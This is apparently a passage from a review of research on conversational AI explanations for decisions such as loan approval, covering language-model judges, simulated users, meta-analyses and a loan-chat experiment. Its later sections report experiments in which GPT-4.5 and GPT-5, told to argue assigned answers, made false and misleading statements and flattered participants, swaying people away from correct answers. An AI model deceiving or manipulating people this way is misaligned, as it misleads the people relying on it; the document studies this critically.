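The bias can also go in the opposite direction and make helpful questions look harmful. An officer might ask one question about each easy file and get 85% of those files right, then ask six about each hard file and get 60% right. Her accuracy would be lower where she asked more questions, even if every question helped.

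A study by Feustel, Schindler and colleagues shows how this can affect published results. Its 80 participants talked to a system about credit and diabetes predictions, and half of their dialogues offered background arguments, such as why lenders care about savings. Some participants discussed a prediction model that the researchers had trained on reversed labels to make it systematically wrong. In credit dialogues about this faulty model, average agreement with its decisions was 4.15 out of 5 when people had requested the arguments and 3.30 when they had not.

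Feustel, Schindler and colleagues warn that the arguments may have made wrong predictions more convincing. That may be true, but users chose whether to request the arguments, and people who already found the prediction plausible may have been more curious about the reasons behind it. Both groups were also small, with 13 dialogues in the first and 27 in the second.

Another result from the study is better evidence because it compares dialogues where the researchers made the arguments available with dialogues where they didn't. People used counterfactuals in 71% of dialogues without the arguments and 36% of those with them. So offering general background like these arguments reduced the use of counterfactuals, which describe the actual model. The system contributed to this because it suggested counterfactuals only when it had no argument to offer.

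To estimate the effect of asking more questions, a researcher can remind a random half of the officers to ask about anything unusual. Suppose the reminder raises the average from two questions per file to four, and accuracy from 68% to 70%. Each extra question then adds about one percentage point of accuracy among officers who respond to the reminder. This estimate assumes the reminder improves accuracy only by prompting questions, which is doubtful if it also makes officers read the file more carefully.

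### Language models as judges

Reading thousands of replies is slow, so researchers increasingly use language models to do it. *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* (2025) proposes having one model play different kinds of user while another judges the dialogue on criteria such as relevance and engagement. It argues that studies with real people can't feasibly cover every kind of user on every task, but acknowledges doubts about whether model judges can stand in for people.

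A judge that makes few mistakes can still raise many false alarms. Zhang and colleagues trained a small detector of false statements about AI, which was right 79.5% of the time. If it is equally accurate on true and false replies, and 15 of an assistant's 100 replies are false, it will catch about 12 of them but also flag about 17 true ones, so most flagged replies will be true. Current language models should be more accurate, but false alarms will still outnumber correct ones if the assistant's errors are rare enough.

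Judges are likely to do best on narrow questions, such as whether a reply gives the same direction of effect as the SHAP output beside it. Asking them which reply would help a person more is much riskier, because reward models were poor at predicting which plans helped people. Researchers can test a judge by taking replies known to be true, swapping two features or reversing a direction in some of them, and counting how many errors the judge misses and how many true replies it flags as wrong.

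### Simulated users

A language model can also take the place of the person who receives the explanation. Guo and colleagues did this in an audit that applied their decision framework. They trained two small language models, one on toxic comments and one on harmless ones. They then gave Qwen3-14B a prompt and the text that one of the small models had generated from it, and had it classify that model as toxic or not. In some conditions, they also gave it descriptions of one to five patterns in the small model's internal activity.

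One or two descriptions didn't raise the simulated auditor's accuracy, while three, four and five raised it by 2, 3 and 4 percentage points. An ideal reasoner could learn little more from the descriptions after the third. Guo and colleagues conclude that the simulated auditor failed to use much of the available information, and suggest training as a remedy.

This is a reasonable test of Qwen3-14B as an auditor, but no people took part, so it doesn't measure how much the descriptions would help a human auditor. Qwen3-14B had also written the descriptions, so it was reading its own wording. It was told to act as a security analyst only when it was given descriptions. That difference can't explain the rise from one description to five, because all five conditions with descriptions used the same instructions.

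Studies that compare simulated users with real people give mixed results. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, had 14 models repeat adapted versions of five human studies of explanations. They care mainly about whether the models rank the explanations as people did. Two badly calibrated thermometers can agree on which room is warmer, and in the same way a simulated user can get the scores wrong but the order right. The order is guaranteed to survive if

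|ε₁ − ε₂| < |μ₁ − μ₂|

where μ₁ and μ₂ are people's average scores with two explanations, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the model's errors in estimating them.

This condition is hard to meet when explanations have similar effects. In one of the human studies, people learning about blood alcohol scored 63.6% with counterfactual explanations, 61.4% with causal ones and 59.0% with neither. The model's errors on the first two would have to differ by less than 2.2 points to guarantee that it ranks them correctly.

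In another study, 70 healthcare professionals had each used one of three dashboards to improve a prediction model. For 12 of the 14 language models, the ranking of the dashboards correlated positively with the human ranking, but only five of these correlations were clear. With three dashboards, a random ranking correlates positively half the time. Kenny and colleagues present simulation as an addition to user studies. The human studies they chose tested dashboards and fixed explanations, so their results may not carry over to chat.

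Simulated users do worse at predicting how often people rely on an AI. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) used an experiment in which 50 people saw the start of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. The AI's answers covered five subjects and used confident, moderate or doubtful language.

Testing a simulated user only on confident AI answers can make it seem a much better substitute for people than it is. When the AI sounded confident about college mathematics, people relied on it 90.1% of the time, and a simulated user based on the model Phi 3.5 did so 94.8% of the time. When the AI sounded doubtful, people's reliance fell to 14.6%, but the simulated user's fell only to 83.3%.

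The best of the simulated users was off by 22.5 percentage points on average. Its estimates of how reliance differed between subjects were off by 8.3 points. Assuming no difference would have been off by 4.6 points, and repeating the experiment with new people by an expected 3.5. Wang and Hu conclude that these models can't replace human measurements of reliance. The models tested are all old and fairly small, so current ones may do better, but they would need the same kind of test.

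*Lost in Simulation* (2026) also concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for real ones. In that study, people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria completed tasks by chatting with an AI agent, with about 40 people in each group.

Simulated users can still be useful for rehearsing a study. In *UXAgent* (2025), five researchers examined data from 60 simulated shoppers on a website. They found the behaviour too detailed to seem human but said it would help them improve their study before recruiting anyone. *ConSim* (2025) uses simulated users to identify which explanations may be worth testing with people.

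Simulated officers can ask the loan assistant the same question in many ways, refer back to earlier replies, or build a false claim into a question, such as "since her income counted against her". The researcher can then check the replies against the function outputs. This should reveal misread questions, lost context, invented numbers and contradictions, as well as problems with the study. For instance, some SHAP charts failed to display in Feustel, Rach and colleagues' study, and a trial run with screenshots might have caught this.

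Simulation can't show whether a busy officer will open the chat, stop reading after two lines or give in to a persuasive reply. Running the model 10,000 times only gives a more precise estimate of the model's behaviour, not the officers'. A simulated officer also has no information about the applicant beyond what the researcher puts in the prompt, so it can't show whether the conversation would lead a real officer to use something she knows that isn't in the file.

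## What controlled studies have found

Across many experiments, explaining an AI's advice improved people's decisions slightly on average. In experiments about loans, criminal defendants and bike rentals, letting people question or probe the explanation produced no clear further improvement. In the loan experiment, people who chatted with a language model also accepted more of the AI's mistakes than people who saw only the AI's advice.

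### Average effects

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies. The studies use different tasks and scores, so the analysis converts their results to a common scale, often Hedges' g. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, corrected for small samples.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

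The second result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and where the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI (g = −0.54). In experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues cite as an example, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. With photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. One possible reason is that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. Loan approval looks more like the hotel reviews, since in the loan study's pilot people alone got about 60% right and the AI got 70%.

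Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments that included explanations and those that didn't, and they suggest that researchers put less effort into studying explanations. This advice goes further than their evidence supports. The experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, and these differences could easily hide an effect of explanations.

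A better test compares people who saw advice with an explanation to people in the same experiment who saw only the advice. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pools such comparisons in a review of 33 studies from 27 articles. All the studies used decisions with right or wrong answers and had different people in each condition. People did better with AI advice and an explanation than with no help (g = 0.52), but most of that gain came from the advice. Adding an explanation to the advice had an effect of only g = 0.09 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16).

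Even this small gain may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which rises when, for example, researchers don't explain how they assigned people to groups or drop participants afterwards. The weakest studies reported the largest gains from explanations:

| Risk of bias | Gain over advice alone (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
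| High | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

(The paper gives a p-value of 0.02 for the middle row, which doesn't fit an interval that includes zero.) Without the high-risk studies, the average falls to 0.07 and is no longer significant.

If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, as it did in the loan study, a g of 0.09 means about one more correct decision in a hundred. An experiment would need roughly 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, so it is not surprising that single studies disagree about whether explanations help.

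The kind of explanation didn't clearly matter. The average gain was 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Haag sorted explanations by their content, not by whether people could ask questions about them, so the averages don't show what conversation adds.

Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, ran an unusually large experiment in which 4,302 online workers classified radiology reports as normal or abnormal. Some had no AI, some saw its prediction, and some saw the prediction with an explanation, which improved their performance. If the three groups were about equal in size, the experiment could reliably detect a g of around 0.1, so a gain could be statistically significant without exceeding the average in the meta-analysis.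 Explanations can also help more easily with this task than with loan approval, because participants could check the evidence in the radiologist's written findings, whereas nothing in a loan file settles whether the applicant will repay.

### Changing the facts and rerunning the AI

*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) tested a simple form of two-way explanation in which people could change the facts of a case and see how the AI's prediction changed. These what-if queries are not a dialogue, but they let people choose the question, which is one of the main things a conversation offers.

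In two of the three tasks, people predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, using records from the ICPSR and COMPAS datasets. In the third, they guessed someone's profession from a short biography. Interactive explanations didn't improve decisions in any task, but in both reoffending tasks, people who had them were more likely to call the AI's help useful.

An exploratory analysis by Liu and colleagues suggests a reason. When asked which facts mattered for reoffending, people with interactive explanations named age and race more often and were worse at identifying the facts that most influenced the model's predictions. They also made more mistakes when they disagreed with the AI. They may have used the interactive explanations to test what they already suspected. The researchers didn't assign anyone to test particular facts, so this is only a plausible explanation, but it is a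 real concern for a chat in which the officer chooses all the questions.

Liu and colleagues also varied whether the cases resembled the AI's training data. One way to do this is to train the AI on older defendants and test it on younger ones. People with the AI tended to do worse than the AI alone on familiar cases, but in the reoffending tasks they occasionally did slightly better than it on unfamiliar cases, where they also followed fewer of its wrong predictions. Most experiments test the AI on familiar cases, which may understate what people can contribute. A bank's applicants change over the years, so a trial of a loan assistant should include some who differ from those in the training data.

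### The loan experiment in full

The study by He and colleagues is unusually useful because it compares several kinds of chat with a dashboard of the same explanations. Its 306 participants, in five groups, all judged the same ten loan applications. Every group saw the AI's advice, which came from XGBoost, a standard method for predicting from tables of data.

- The advice-alone group got no explanations.
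- The dashboard group could open five kinds of explanation: SHAP values, a counterfactual, what-if queries, partial dependence plots and the path through a decision tree.
- The scripted-chat group reached the same five by choosing questions from a menu.
- The evaluative-chat group used a version that also brought up the three facts each person had named as most important to their first decision. It was meant to make people compare their own reasons with the AI's.
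- The language-model group could type any question to GPT-4, which chose among the five explanations and put them into words.

In the chat groups, participants had to look at at least two explanations before moving on. They received £4, plus five pence for each correct decision, so perfect accuracy added only 50 pence.

| | Advice alone | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Evaluative chat | Language-model chat |
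|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Agreement with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Right advice followed | 76% | 86% | 90% | 85% | 87% |
| Wrong advice followed | 70% | 85% | 87% | 85% | 93% |
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Average time, minutes | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

The paper doesn't report the two rows about right and wrong advice, but they follow from the rows above them. The AI was right on seven of the ten loans and wrong on three, so

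Wrong advice followed = (agreement − accuracy + 0.3) ÷ 0.6

For the language-model group, this gives (0.89 − 0.63 + 0.3) ÷ 0.6 = 0.93. "Followed" here includes cases where people had chosen the AI's answer before seeing it.

No group matched the AI's accuracy of 70%. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the groups (p = 0.059). He and colleagues had set a stricter threshold of 0.0125 because they were testing four hypotheses.

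The scripted chat looks best, five percentage points above advice alone, but people could have gained that much just by agreeing with the AI more often. By Schoeffer and colleagues' formula, someone who follows 74% of this AI's advice at random can expect to be right 59.6% of the time. Following 89% at random raises that to 65.6%, a gain of six points without any better judgement about which advice to follow.

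People who used the language-model chat did worse than if they had agreed with the AI equally often but at random. Compared with people who saw only the advice, they followed more right advice, which added about 0.8 correct loan decisions per person, but also more wrong advice, which removed about 0.7. If people kept following right and wrong advice at the same rates, the chat would lower accuracy whenever the AI was right less than about two-thirds of the time. The AI in this study was right only slightly more often than that.

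Comparing the scripted chat with the dashboard isolates the effect of conversation. Chat users were two points more accurate, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 6 points, although they spent 18 minutes longer on the study. With groups of 61, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least five or six points, so it could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

### How solid the fall in self-reliance is

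When the AI's advice was wrong, people who had first answered correctly kept their answer 57% of the time with advice alone, but only 11% to 29% of the time with explanations. The evidence for this drop in the measure, called RSR, is much stronger (p < 0.001) than the evidence for any change in accuracy. RSR was also significantly lower in the language-model group than in the dashboard group.

Still, each person saw only three wrong recommendations, and each of these counts towards RSR only if the person's initial answer was right. The published averages imply that fewer than two cases per person counted. The standard deviations are also close to the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1, as they would be if most people scored either 0 or 1.

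The results may also depend on which three loans were used. The model was wrong about all three, two of them with high confidence, and in two cases it rejected a creditworthy applicant. Other mistakes might have been easier to catch, or the chat might have revealed more about them. The experiment is good evidence that explanations made people accept these particular mistakes, but weaker evidence about an AI's mistakes in general.

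The result for the language-model chat needs extra caution because He and colleagues added that group as a follow-up after preregistering the other four. Its participants may have differed from the others in ways that random assignment would have evened out. They also excluded 107 of the 352 people recruited for the first four groups, mostly for failing attention checks. If the long chat sessions made more people fail those checks, the remaining groups would no longer be quite comparable.

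The transcripts suggest that the chat could have increased over-reliance by seeming to offer a second opinion. Chat users sent 1,946 messages, about three per loan, and around 40% were questions suggested on the screen. Some people asked the assistant whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy. If an assistant answers by repeating the loan model's output, users may take this as confirmation, even though the assistant has made no independent assessment of the applicant.

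The paper's abstract is more favourable to conversation than its results are. He and colleagues write there that the chat can bring better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but they found no significant difference between the two in understanding or trust. Scores on one trust scale did rise, but only compared with people who had no explanations, which they counted as partial support for their hypothesis about trust. The results did not support their hypotheses about understanding, appropriate reliance or the evaluative chat.

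A 2026 study of drone intrusion detection with 57 participants reports many of the same figures, so it does not count as an independent replication.

### Persuasive explanations

If a chat changes decisions mainly by making people more willing to accept advice, the wording of its explanations could matter. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* tested this without dialogue by comparing GPT-4o's predictions alone with the same predictions plus explanations of varying persuasiveness. GPT-4o predicted students' results correctly about two-thirds of the time and people's incomes about three-quarters of the time.

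Each participant made 20 decisions, and the explanations appeared word by word, as they would in a chatbot. Marusich and colleagues had predicted that more persuasive explanations would lower accuracy, but accuracy didn't differ significantly among the groups (p = 0.44), although people's reliance on the AI did (p = 0.03). Only 80 people saw each kind of explanation, so the experiment could have missed a gain or loss several times the average in the meta-analysis.

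Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive explanations made people slower and worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. This result needs to be tested in a larger study before anyone relies on it. Palod and colleagues saw a related pattern in their exam experiment, where one-sided explanations led people to accept more of both the right and the wrong answers.

Participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, and explanations still made them rely more on the AI. This may have been sensible, because both AIs were usually right and participants mostly learned from the feedback that following the advice worked.

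### An AI told to argue a side

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people had real conversations with an AI. The researchers assigned the AI a right or wrong answer and told it to persuade the person as effectively as possible, with permission to make false statements. 94% of its conversations contained a false statement when it defended a wrong answer, compared with 7% when it defended a right one. The results show what a persuasive AI can do to people's decisions, but they don't measure how often an ordinary assistant misleads people.

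Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with the AI for up to five minutes each. The first four conversations gave the AI a track record. In the fifth, the AI always argued against their answer.

In the first experiment, 123 students discussed questions with GPT-4.5 and learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, about which they had little confidence, GPT-4.5 changed their minds 95% of the time if it had been right in all four earlier conversations, 80% if it had been right in half of them, and 61% if it had always been wrong. The students learned from its record, but not enough. Most of those whose AI had always been wrong still took its advice, even though they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

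The second experiment removed the feedback, and the AI's record made no difference to how often it changed students' minds (90%, 88% and 89% of the time). Students who had just heard four wrong arguments in a row were about as easy to persuade as students who had heard four right ones.

The third experiment, with 420 students, assigned the feedback at random. It also made persuasion harder by using, as the last question, the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The AI always argued for the wrong answer. Half the participants had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint giving the AI's answer without reasons. The table shows how often participants gave up their correct answer.

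| | AI right in the first four | AI wrong in the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Overall, conversations led 42% of people to abandon an answer they were almost sure of, compared with 17% for hints. The hints contained no explanations, so this result doesn't compare conversational explanations with static ones. A written argument for the wrong answer might have been just as persuasive as the conversation.

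Feedback protected people from an AI with a bad record, but it also made them more likely to follow an AI with a good record when it was wrong. In that situation, 67% of people who got feedback followed the AI's mistaken advice, compared with 38% of those who didn't.

Loan officers get feedback too late to learn much from it, so they are closer to the no-feedback groups. Practicing on old applications with known outcomes could give them some earlier feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* argues for such learning more generally, on the grounds that outcome feedback helps people judge both their own accuracy and the AI's. It also recodes the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed by how much opportunity each gave people to learn.

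Jones and colleagues did not pay students for correct answers, and the stakes were low. The students might have defended their answers harder if mistakes had had consequences. Subject knowledge seemed to offer little protection, since those who rated themselves more expert were no harder to persuade. But few claimed advanced knowledge, so this may not apply to experienced loan officers. People who enjoy mental effort were somewhat harder to persuade.

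### Human advisers and AI advisers

In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. Each adviser was assigned an answer to argue for, and everyone got feedback. Across all conversations, people ended up with the AI's assigned answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. These figures include cases where the adviser and the person agreed from the start. When they disagreed in their first conversation, the person ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 50% of the time.

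The human advisers were online participants who often knew little about the question, and about half the time they had to argue against their own answer. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. The comparison shows that GPT-5 was more persuasive than an unprepared stranger, but a loan officer who didn't consult an AI would probably ask an experienced colleague.

GPT-5 was more persuasive than human advisers, but this did not mean better decisions. In the last conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the person and was right about half the time. GPT-5 persuaded people in 78% of cases when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, compared with 65% and 33% for human advisers. If exactly half the advice is right, people end up with the correct answer about 58% of the time after talking to the AI and 66% after talking to a person. At these rates, the AI would be the better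 adviser only if it was right in more than about 70% of disagreements. This calculation is tentative, because the difference in persuasion rates between right and wrong advice did not itself differ significantly between GPT-5 and human advisers.

### Evidence that conversation can expose a wrong answer

The most encouraging evidence for conversation also comes from Jones and colleagues. In their third experiment, some people got no feedback and disagreed with the AI in one of the first four rounds. Conversations persuaded 81% of them when the AI was right and 48% when it was wrong. Hints persuaded 25% when the AI was right and 32% when it was wrong.

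Using the earlier formulas, discrimination (d′) was 0.93 with conversations and −0.21 with hints, so the people who had conversations were much better at telling right advice from wrong. They were also more willing to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong (c was −0.41 with conversations and 0.57 with hints). If the AI is right in half of these disagreements, people end up with the correct answer about 67% of the time after a conversation and 47% after a hint.

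One question shows how this can happen. A sourdough starter doubles in size every day for ten days, and the person must say on which day it was half its final size. The answer is day nine. When the AI had to argue for day five, it abandoned that answer 54% of the time, because working through the doubling shows that day five is wrong. A one-line hint can suggest day five without working through the doubling.

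This result is tentative, partly because the analysis was exploratory. In that experiment, one group heard only right advice in the early rounds and the other only wrong advice, so the effect of the AI's honesty in a given conversation is hard to separate from the effect of its record. On the first question, where it had no record, the difference was small (65% for right advice and 59% for wrong). And because the hints came without reasons, the benefit may have come from seeing an argument rather than from being able to reply to it.

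Pooling the first and last conversations across all four experiments avoids the problem with the AI's record. In the pooled data, the AI persuaded people 81% of the time when it was right and 71% when it was wrong. There was almost no gap when people were 50% confident, but when they were 90% confident, the AI persuaded about 77% of those who had started out wrong and 60% of those who had started out right.

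Conversation seems to help people reject a false argument mainly when they already have good reason to believe the opposite. For example, it might help the loan officer reject a false argument about an applicant who has just arrived from abroad, if she knows how moving countries affects a credit history. It is less likely to help with a file she is unsure about, which is when she would most want advice.

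Noticing a bad argument also didn't make people more wary of the AI afterwards. Without feedback, the students resisted more of the AI's wrong arguments than its right ones in the early rounds, but the AI's record had no significant effect on how often they trusted it in the last round. They seem to have treated each disagreement as a separate case rather than as evidence of how reliable the AI was.

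### What may differ with newer models

None of these experiments used a language model from late 2026. Vaccaro and colleagues stopped collecting studies in June 2023, and Liu and colleagues used classifiers that predate today's chatbots. The loan study's chat used GPT-4, the persuasive explanations came from GPT-4o, and Jones and colleagues used GPT-4.5 in three experiments and GPT-5 in the last.

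A current language model would probably relay a SHAP chart more accurately than GPT-4 did and detect more of the questions that rest on a misunderstanding. In the loan study, people who used the language-model chat did worst on the test of which facts mattered to the loan model, and a better assistant might fix that. But the loan model would still be wrong three times in ten. To improve decisions, the assistant would have to help the officer recognise those errors, and explaining the loan model's reasoning more clearly may not do that.

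The differences between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 give some idea of how AI persuasion may develop. On comparable questions, GPT-4.5 abandoned 4.6% of the wrong answers it had to defend, while GPT-5 never gave in during 702 conversations. GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5. When defending a wrong answer, GPT-5 made misleading statements in 84% of conversations, compared with 66% for GPT-4.5, and both models made outright false statements in nearly all such conversations. The participants and the study design also changed, so the change of model may not explain all of these differences. When an AI never contradicts itself or gives in, people lose one sign they could use to recognize that it is wrong.

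That applies to an AI instructed to win the argument. A bank could instead tell the same model to look for reasons the loan advice might be wrong, and a more capable model should find better ones. None of the three language-model studies tested such an assistant. The evaluative chat in the loan study came closest because it compared the AI's reasons with the officer's own. However, it followed a script and could not determine which difference mattered for a particular applicant.

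Better models also leave people less room to improve on the AI's decisions. In the loan study, people had room to help because the AI was wrong on three loans in ten and people alone were nearly as good. Vaccaro and colleagues found that when the AI alone outperformed people alone, a person and an AI together did worse than the AI alone. More kinds of decisions will fall into this group as AI improves.
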